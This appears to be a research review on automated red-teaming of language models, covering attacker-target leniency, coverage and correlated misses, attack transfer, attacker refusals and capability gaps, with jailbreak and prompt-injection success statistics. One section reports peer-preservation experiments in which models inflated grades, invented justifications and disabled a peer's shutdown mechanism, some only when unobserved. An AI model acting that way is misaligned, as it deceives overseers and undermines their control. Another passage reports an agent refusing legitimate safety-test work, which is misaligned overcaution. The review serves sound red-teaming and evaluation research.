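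Kour and colleagues also judged the evidence insufficient to say the opposite, that attackers are more effective against their own type. Most of the differences are small, and GPT-3.5 was the judge as well as an attacker and a target. Mixtral was both the strongest attacker and the weakest target, which Kour and colleagues attribute to limited safety training. It would therefore do well against itself whether or not similarity helped.

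Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, provide a second comparison, with more capable models. The researchers, from the company Scale AI, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as attackers against four targets. They measured the ASR over 200 goals:

| Attacker | Target: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Target: GPT-4o | Target: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Target: Llama 3.1 405B |
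|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 93.0% | 24.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 91.0% | 14.5% | 93.5% |

Claude's attack success rate (ASR) against itself was only 14.5% because Claude was a hard target, not because it was lenient as an attacker. Both attackers' ASRs were 67 points lower against Claude than against Gemini, and Claude trailed Gemini by 9.5 points against both targets. Claude's resistance plausibly comes from Anthropic's particular safety training, as Kritz and colleagues suggest.

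Equal gaps could still hide leniency if Claude held back against itself while Gemini was unusually good at attacking itself. Against the two unrelated targets, Claude trailed Gemini by only 2 points (GPT-4o) and 3 points (Llama), which might suggest that Claude did hold back against itself. But both attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against these targets, which left little room for a larger gap.

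Comparing the odds of success (successes divided by failures) reduces this problem. Gemini's odds were about 1.3 times Claude's against GPT-4o, 1.9 times against Llama, 2.3 times against Gemini and 1.9 times against Claude. Claude's disadvantage when attacking itself was therefore within the range seen against the other targets. With only 200 goals, though, the difference between the two 67-point gaps is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

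Other comparisons of attackers leave it largely unclear whether models go easy on themselves or their relatives. Panfilov and colleagues' study of some 600 attacker-target pairs is mainly about capability. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained as an attacker, succeeds against related models, but it may succeed less often than it would against unrelated ones.

The ASR also doesn't measure how hard an attacker tried. An attacker might put less effort into testing a relative but know better what works on it, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers could measure effort separately by counting how often the attacker refuses or gives up early, and by having people rate the strength of its attempts without knowing the target. They could then change the target's name between runs to see whether the attacker's effort depends on which model it thinks it is testing.

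### Models that protect other models

Experiments on "peer preservation" provide the clearest evidence that some models will deliberately distort an assessment of another model. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz placed models in a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown.

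*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models in the study protected their peers to some degree. Some graders raised a weak model's marks to keep it above the shutdown threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. When managing files, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a good history. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown.

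The experiments show that some models can favour a peer when grading it, but the models in them weren't acting as attackers, so the results don't show that a model would favour a peer when asked to make it fail. An attacker could protect a model by deliberately writing weak prompts. This would be harder to notice than a grader changing a mark, because an independent check of the answers would reveal the changed mark, whereas the failed attacks would make the target look robust.

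Peer-preservation was stronger towards peers that had cooperated before, but it also appeared with uncooperative ones. Kahn cites separate work by Google DeepMind which found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of completing a goal. The resistance almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the scenarios did include information about each model's relationship with the peer and about the threatened shutdown.

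A tester can withhold both kinds of information, since an attacker doesn't need to know what will happen to a target that fails. Withholding them may help more than choosing an attacker from another developer. If models protect peers because of past cooperation, or because they object to shutdowns in general, an unrelated attacker might also protect the target. Checks for favouritism should also resemble ordinary tests, because some models changed the scores only when they believed nobody was watching.

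### Auditors in developers' own assessments

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's cards rely partly on an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model acts as the auditor, and a separate model, the judge, scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

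All three models may still come from the same developer. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model, an earlier release, was "mostly evaluated by Claude". Models with different product names can be even more closely related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. If a tester used one to audit the other, the auditor would be close to a same-weights attacker.

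The effect of any leniency depends on which models are being compared. In its July 2026 system card, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, with better scores than Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Equal leniency towards all Claude models wouldn't affect this ranking, but extra leniency towards the models most like the auditor could. Comparisons with other developers' models are more vulnerable, because even equal leniency towards all Claude models would distort them.

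In Anthropic's pilot of Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. A little leniency could have produced that gap. But Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models for both flattering users and encouraging their delusions, which counts against blanket favouritism towards Claude. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the auditor or report repeating the test with another developer's auditor. Anthropic does warn that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it is being tested complicates precise comparisons.

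A check by a related model can't settle whether models go easy on themselves or their relatives. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's May 2026 system card includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Such a review might catch mistakes or omissions, but a Claude reviewer may share the blind spots and preferences of a Claude auditor.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic adapted its auditing agents so that it could compare models from different developers. When a rival runs the test, a developer no longer controls how its own model is assessed, but the tester has a commercial interest in finding faults. An auditor refined on its developer's own models may also be better at finding the kinds of failure those models have. It could then make them look worse by comparison and miss failures peculiar to the rival's models. If the auditor favours related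 models, the comparison would instead be biased towards its developer's models.

Running both companies' auditors on both companies' models, with the same scenarios and a fixed panel of judges, would help separate these effects from real differences between the models. Researchers could then calculate, as for Kritz and colleagues' results, whether each auditor finds fewer failures in its own company's models than the other auditor's results would predict. The two companies would need to run enough scenarios to detect a small difference, and people would have to check a sample of the transcripts for failures that both auditors or all the judges missed.

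The evidence of partiality is considerably stronger for judges than for attackers. Some judges favour themselves or related models even after correction for quality, although the effect varies and familiarity may explain much of it. The most direct evidence on attackers comes from two small comparisons of models released by 2024, and neither shows leniency. In both, the attackers sought harmful answers to set goals, while an auditor in an open-ended audit has more freedom to choose what to pursue and when to stop. On present evidence, a tester worried about favouritism has more reason to replace a related judge than a related attacker.

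## What a different attacker finds and misses

An attacker can work at full strength against every target and still miss failures because it never tries the inputs that would trigger them. Adding a second attacker that misses the same failures raises the cost of the test with little benefit. The value of a different attacker therefore depends mainly on its coverage and on how often both attackers miss the same failures.

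### Why the attack success rate does not measure coverage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals on the tester's list that the attacker achieves, while coverage is the share of all the target's failures that it finds. Nobody knows how many failures the target has. The help-desk assistant with the secret PIN might reveal it in a maintenance form, write it out in words, or send it off after reading an instruction hidden in an email. An attacker that finds only the maintenance form gets the same credit for this goal as one that finds all three. If the developer then fixes only that failure, the other two remain undetected.

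Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much a single ASR can leave out. They ran PAIR on 100 goals with Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, once with each of the three sets of attacker instructions published with the method. Against Mistral 7B, the three versions had ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%, but at least one version succeeded on 88% of the goals, a figure they call union coverage. If the versions' successes had been independent, union coverage would have been 93%, so the versions missed the same goals only slightly more often than expected by chance. Some of the gain comes from making three times as many attempts. They also tried 36 settings of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The best setting had an ASR of 17%, and union coverage was 43%.

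Union coverage is still a share of a fixed list of goals, so it misses any failure that nobody listed. It also doesn't measure how many distinct weaknesses the successful attacks exploit. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, compared three defences and found that PI-Guard lowered the ASR most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

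The same study shows that an attacker with a free choice of methods may neglect a good one. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When restricted to a single class of technique, it succeeded in 64%. A tester who saw only the first result would have underestimated the model's vulnerability to that class of technique, even though the attacker had been free to use it.

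An attacker that succeeds less often can search more widely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had models repeatedly try to break into the same deliberately insecure computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o mini in 56%, but GPT-4o mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, and the study recommends it for finding as many routes as possible. By contrast, *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers that learn by trial and error often succeed within a narrow range of attacks.

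Some studies use ASR to mean the share of individual attempts that succeed, which is an even weaker measure of coverage. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 models. Only 0.5% of the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, covering all 37 scenarios.

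### What a second attacker adds

Suppose that two attackers each find 60% of a target's failures, so each misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the failures, and together they find 84%. If they tend to miss the same failures, the share missed by both is larger:

missed by both = (miss rate)² + correlation × miss rate × find rate

The correlation between two attackers' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both attackers miss exactly the same failures. If each attacker misses 40% of failures and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28%, so together they find 72%.

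| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | Found by at least one | Gain from the second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 24 points |
| 0.25 | 22% | 78% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 12 points |
| 0.75 | 34% | 66% | 6 points |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | none |

A correlation of 0.5 thus halves what the second attacker adds, so a weaker attacker is worth considering if it is independent. An independent attacker that found only 30% of the failures would miss 70% of those the first one missed, leaving 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% unfound. It would add as much as an attacker that finds 60% but whose misses correlate with the first one's at 0.5.

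This calculation applies when a tester adds an attacker. If the tester instead replaces one attacker with another, the find rate is the new attacker's alone, whatever the correlation between the two, and the misses can include failures the old attacker would have found.

### The precedent from software engineering

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, two would seldom be wrong on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

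Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together.

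The programmers hadn't worked together, so the overlap must have come from what they had in common: the specification, similar training, and a problem with some parts that almost everyone found hard. Critics replied that students working on one small problem might not represent professional teams. The experiment showed that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently, so anyone who relies on independence has to measure it. It didn't show that extra versions are useless.

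### How alike models' errors are

A measure of shared error has to allow for coincidence. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, so they will match on 82% without being related. Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

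If the two models match on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two attackers with equal find rates, the same formula gives the correlation between their misses in the calculation above.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure for multiple-choice questions as CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). CAPA keeps the formula but redefines observed and chance agreement. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Two different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement, and CAPA distinguishes a model that is 51% sure of an answer from one that is 99% sure. Chance agreement becomes the probability that two independent models, with the same accuracies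 as the pair being compared, would both be right or choose the same wrong option. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. So the strong, well-trained models that testers would most like to use as attackers may also be the ones whose errors overlap most.

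*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the analysis of more than 350 models cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, estimated how much the developer matters. On one set of results, having the same developer raised agreement between two models' wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points, while one standard deviation more accuracy in either model raised it by about 5.5. On a larger set covering 349 models, the same developer added 6.6 points and the same base architecture another 7.6. But even for unrelated models of average accuracy, wrong answers agreed about 40% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Changing developer therefore removed some of the overlap but left most of it.

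Models from different developers can also have a connection that isn't public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Comparing models' shared errors with random choice exaggerates how similar the models are, because models in general tend to choose some wrong answers more than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found shared error above that baseline.

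They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program. Two texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns, even if they differ in meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). The relationship between writing similarity and shared error was modest, and on six of the ten benchmarks individually it could have been due to chance. Still, a tester could use this comparison to choose between candidate attackers, because it needs only their ordinary output.

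The overlap is larger in some fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions. Forecasts exaggerate the overlap, because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster. If two attackers each had 60% coverage and their misses correlated at 0.77, using both would raise coverage to only about 66%.

None of these studies had the models attack anything, and agreement on a wrong answer matters less in a safety test than in a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A safety test needs only one attacker to find a failure, because the judge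 can then confirm it from the target's reply. Attackers that share many errors can therefore still be useful together, as long as they don't miss exactly the same failures.

### Tests with known failures

Researchers can measure coverage directly when they already know what there is to find, as in software security, where public databases record known flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive models the source code of eight projects containing 95 known flaws. Each model searched the code four times. A judge that didn't know which model had written a report gave credit only if the report identified the same code, cause, attack conditions and impact as the known flaw.

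The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four searches. One search by each of the four leading models found 68 on average, and twelve searches divided among three cheap models found 70. Using different models found more flaws than repeating the best one, but much of the improvement came from searching again, since going from one search to four added 12 to 20 flaws per model. A tester who wants to measure what a different attacker adds should therefore compare it with another run of the first attacker. Comparing two attackers with a single run of one would attribute the benefit of the extra run to the second model.

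The models' misses were far from independent. At the find rates that Simecek and colleagues report, ten independent models would together be expected to miss fewer than one of the 95 flaws, but all ten models missed 11. Nine of those 11 were in C code, where the models generally did worst. The true overlap may be larger, because an AI system built by the researchers' company, AISLE, had found all 95 flaws earlier. Flaws that current AI systems cannot find therefore had little chance of being included.

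*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with results from 24 model configurations, each run twice. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration found 160 of these (60.4%), and 38 were each found by only one model. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found across its two runs combined.

For failures of language models themselves, the kind of attack can matter as much as which attacker writes it. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) corrupted the material given to four models with either a false conclusion or false evidence. In every model, each kind of corruption caused some failures that the other did not. One model, Jev 1.13, solved 1,365 tasks with clean material but only 13.4% of those tasks under both kinds of corruption. A tester can vary the kind of attack without buying or training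 a new attacker.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

A tester usually has no list of known failures, but the overlap between the failures two attackers find gives a rough idea of how many remain. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecologists, who mark and release some fish, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that the first attacker finds 60 failures, the second finds 50, and 30 appear in both lists. The second attacker has found half of the first one's failures. If it also found half of all the failures, its 50 must be half of about 100:

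estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two attackers have found 80 different failures (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain.

This estimate assumes that the attackers' misses are independent. When misses are correlated, the lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose the target has 100 failures and the misses correlate at about 0.4. The attackers still find 60 and 50, but now share 40, so the formula gives a total of 75. Since the attackers have found 70 different failures, the tester concludes that five remain, when the real number is 30. The more alike the two attackers are, the fewer remaining failures the method estimates. The estimate can also come out too high if the tester gives the attackers different topics, because their lists will then hardly overlap, however thoroughly each one searches.

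*ExploitGym* (2026), in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, shows how large the error can be. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved 91 targets. Claude solved another 56 that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 solved another 26 that Claude missed. The formula then gives an estimated total of 147 × 117 ÷ 91, or about 189, but other models and longer runs brought the number of solved targets to 239. Correlated misses may not explain the whole shortfall, since some targets may have been solvable only with the extra time.

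A tester with many runs or attackers can use a related formula from the statistician Anne Chao. In its usual form, it estimates the number of unseen failures by squaring the number found exactly once and dividing by twice the number found exactly twice. If 40 failures turned up once and 20 turned up twice, about 40 remain unseen (40² ÷ (2 × 20)). *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models and treats the estimate as a minimum. It also warns that the estimate covers only what the same sampling process might still find. A hundred runs of one attacker can therefore show that it has found nearly all the failures it can provoke, but they provide no evidence about failures it would never provoke.

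Both formulas require the tester to decide when two findings are the same failure. With software, the location and cause of a flaw usually settle this. With a language model, two prompts that extract the PIN through different forms might reveal one weakness or two. The broader the categories, the more the lists overlap and the lower the estimate. The tester should set the categories before comparing the lists and report the result as a probable minimum.

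### Reusing attacks found on another model

A tester can save money by searching for attacks on a cheaper substitute model and then replaying the successful ones against the target. This depends on transfer, which means that attacks found on one model also succeed against another.

The prompt-injection competition provides unusually detailed evidence. Participants tried to make AI agents take a harmful action and hide it from the user. From 8,648 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed these against all 13 models in the competition and two more, then recorded how often attacks found on each model worked on each of the others:

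| Model on which people found the attacks | Result on Claude Opus 4.5 | Results on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust | Found there | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

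Attacks found on robust models worked on many other models, while those found on vulnerable models worked mostly on other vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to break a robust model, whereas simpler tricks are enough to break a vulnerable one. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so models from different developers share some failures.

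The exact percentages are less certain. Only 44 attacks in the sample came from Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Some attacks failed when replayed even on the models where people had first found them, although on the Claude and GPT models they worked at least half the time. A failed transfer may therefore reflect an unreliable attack rather than a difference between the models.

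The main danger for a tester is choosing a stand-in that is easier to break than the target. An attacker run against Qwen3 VL would find many successful attacks, but almost none would work on Opus 4.5. The low ASR in the replay would then reflect the choice of stand-in and be very weak evidence that Opus 4.5 is robust. Dziemian and colleagues have published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, chosen because they failed on every closed model. They are useful for trying out a test system, but resisting them doesn't show that a closed model is robust.

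A smaller model from the target's own developer isn't necessarily a good stand-in for the target. Attacks found on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, succeeded on Opus 4.5 at most 10% of the time. Apart from Opus 4.5 itself, only Sonnet 4.5 yielded attacks that exceeded that rate.

A stand-in at least as robust as the target avoids this problem, but it yields few attacks. In the competition, about one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus 4.5, compared with one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. No stand-in, however robust, can reveal a failure that only the target has. Replaying old attacks is an easy way to start a test, but the attacker still needs to search against the target itself. The tester should report the two sets of results separately.

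### What attackers refuse to test

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write test prompts about them, even when it is able to write them. Developers train their models to refuse many of the same things, so several attackers can leave the same categories untested.

Suppose two attackers both refuse to touch subjects that account for 20 of a target's 100 failures. Each finds 60 of the other 80, and their misses within those 80 are independent. They then have 45 findings in common and find 75 failures between them, compared with 84 if their misses were independent across all 100. The shared refusals alone produce a correlation of about 0.38 between their findings. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of failures as 60 × 60 ÷ 45 = 80, which omits the 20 that neither attacker would look for. Adding a third attacker that refuses the same subjects wouldn't correct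 the estimate.

The security company Dreadnode met this problem with an AI agent that plans and runs safety tests from a person's plain-language instructions. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the agent's developers, describes the problem in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The agent sometimes refused to build a legitimate test because the model running it took the tester's aim to be harmful. Models with thorough safety training declined to build tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

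Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to test Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The article calls the model Kimi 2.5, but Dreadnode's own paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), lists Kimi K2 as both attacker and judge. The paper doesn't count refusals or compare Kimi with a model that refused, so the evidence that refusals limit coverage is a practitioner's report. That report is consistent with early work, which chose Vicuna and Mixtral as attackers because they complied. Dreadnode's tests on weapons and child safety were still in progress, so using a compliant attacker had not yet provided full coverage of those areas.

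A model chosen because it will write attacks isn't necessarily a good judge of them. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, but only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak. Another 20 produced partial compliance, and 253 ended in refusal. The system recorded 573 "findings" (85% of 674), 152 of them of low severity. Full and partial successes total 421, exactly 152 fewer than the findings, so the 85% figure seems to include 152 attacks that the system itself classed as refusals.

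Developers can avoid many of these gaps by attacking with a helpful-only model. Outside testers normally can't, unless the developer gives them access. They can instead use an open-weight model that complies, but it may be a weaker attacker than the developer's own. So two equally skilled teams may cover different subjects because only one has an attacker that will write the tests.

Before the main test, a tester can ask the attacker for a few test prompts in every category to find out where it refuses. Logs should separate the attacker's refusals from its failed attacks and from technical faults. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends this separation after its own first draft confused such outcomes and the researchers had to reclassify their runs. If the attacker refuses every prompt on a subject, the report should list that subject as untested, because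 counting those refusals as failed attacks would credit the target with resisting attacks it never received.

Outside testers without a helpful-only model can use a strong safety-trained attacker for the subjects it will work on, and an open-weight model or human experts for the subjects it refuses. Only one attacker then covers the refused subjects, so testers can't estimate what it missed by comparing its list of failures with a second attacker's. The refused subjects tend to be the ones where a missed failure could do the most harm.

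## How capable the attacker must be

An attacker that agrees to write every test may still be too weak to make the target fail. How much a tester loses by switching to a smaller model depends on how closely an attacker's success is tied to its general ability, and on how much training can make up for lower ability.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues have the largest set of results on this question. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four attack methods: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo (which escalates over a conversation) and PAP (which draws on a list of 40 starting strategies). The goals were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts per goal, and each pair's result is the attack success rate (ASR) of whichever method worked best.

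The 22 attackers were open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families. Panfilov and colleagues first removed the attackers' safety training, so that an attacker's refusal would not be mistaken for resistance by the target. The 29 targets included the original versions of these models and closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

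The study measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its exam score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and ASR fell steeply once a target's score passed the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62.

The study combines these two trends in the capability gap, which compares the attacker's score with the target's after converting both to logits:

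capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near its ends. Raising a score from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 0.54, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. Both are ten-point gains, but the second is a bigger improvement because it removes nearly all of the model's remaining errors. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions of the gap. A simple ratio of the scores fitted the data marginally better, but they expect the logit to work better as models' scores approach the exam's maximum.

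They then fitted a separate line for each target:

logit(ASR) = slope × capability gap + intercept

Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The ASR changes fastest in the middle and levels off near 0% and 100%.

For forecasts, the study uses a median line with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79 (1.5 and −0.7 in an earlier version). The sign of the intercept is a problem. Adding −0.79, as the equation above requires, gives an ASR of 31% when attacker and target are equally able. But the formula on one of the study's own graphs subtracts the intercept, which gives 69%. Here are both readings for two models that score 0.62 and 0.85:

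| Attacker and target | Capability gap | ASR if the intercept is subtracted | ASR if it is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 attacks 0.85 | −1.245 | 20% | 5% |
| Equal scores | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.85 attacks 0.62 | +1.245 | 95% | 80% |

The higher figures are probably correct. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line for each of 27 targets and, excluding four outliers, 19 of the remaining 23 lines put the ASR above 50% when attacker and target are equally capable. They also describe attackers as highly effective while they match or exceed the target, which fits 69% much better than 31%. With either set of figures, the weaker model loses most of its effectiveness against the stronger one.

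### What the curve leaves out

The four outliers are the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. All are early releases from Meta, and all resisted attack far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which later Llama models did not match. The fitted lines for individual targets show how large the effect is. The table applies five of them to an attacker that trails the target by 1.245, matches it, or leads it by the same amount:

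| Target | Weaker attacker | Equal attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | under 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 14% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| o3 | 37% | 67% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53% | 95% | over 99% |

An attacker as capable as its target would break Qwen 2.5 32B on nearly every goal and Llama 2 7B on almost none. A tester who knows only the capability gap therefore cannot predict the ASR for a new target with any confidence. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are especially rough. The lines explain only about 30% of the variation in their results, compared with 60% to 80% for most of the open-weight models. No attacker in the study was as capable as either of them, so the last two columns are extrapolations.

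The link between a target's ability and its resistance may not be causal. Newer models tend to score higher on exams and to have had more safety training, so the training could explain their resistance. Panfilov and colleagues use the exam score as a stand-in for a target's defences because developers do not publish better measures, such as how much computing went into safety training.

The exam score is also an imperfect measure of attacking ability. Attackers' average attack success rate correlated more strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. This is weak evidence because capable models do well in nearly every subject, but a tester choosing between two attackers with similar overall scores could reasonably try the more persuasive one first.

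Using a better judge to guide the attack does little to help a weak attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two small attackers and changed only the judge, better judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the prompts did not improve. The attack success rate therefore rose only when it was measured on the top-ranked prompt alone.

The study doesn't report whether same-family pairs deviate from the curve. It groups its curves by the target's family and combines attackers from all families. With results for individual pairs, one could fit each target's line using only attackers from other families, then check whether same-family attackers fall above or below it. With 50 goals per pair, an ASR near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so detecting a modest effect would require many pairs.

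### Small attackers trained for the task

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula could fail if training made a weak model a much stronger attacker, because the model's exam score might hardly change. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training for Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, with OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1 as the target.

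Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, a judge scores each one, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.25 and training reinforces only the last. If all four score 0, the attacker learns nothing from them, which is a serious problem when a weak attacker faces a strong target. The team therefore also rewarded prompts that were coherent, stayed on the goal and followed the assigned strategy, and trained the attacker on single prompts before moving to conversations.

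The table gives the ASR against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench in conversations of up to five turns:

| Attacker | Preparation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Trained to attack | 84.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Refusals removed | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Trained to attack | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals removed | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | Refusals removed | 11.5% |

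The trained 7B model did far better than the untrained 14B one. Based on the slope of Panfilov and colleagues' median line, a rise from 37% to 84.5% corresponds to about 1.29 units of capability gap. An attacker with the 7B model's exam score of 0.46 would need to score about 0.76 to achieve the same rise from general ability alone. This conversion is rough because the two studies used different attack procedures and GPT-4.1 may not follow the median line.

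Removing refusals did not make a model good at attacking. The 14B model without refusals did slightly worse than the ordinary version, and GPT-4o reached only 35.5% even with the Crescendo method. An attacker model must therefore be willing to write attacks, but its willingness is little evidence of skill.

The trained 14B attacker also succeeded against three models not used in its training, with attack success rates between 82% and 88.5%. But these models were small (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a target stronger than GPT-4.1.

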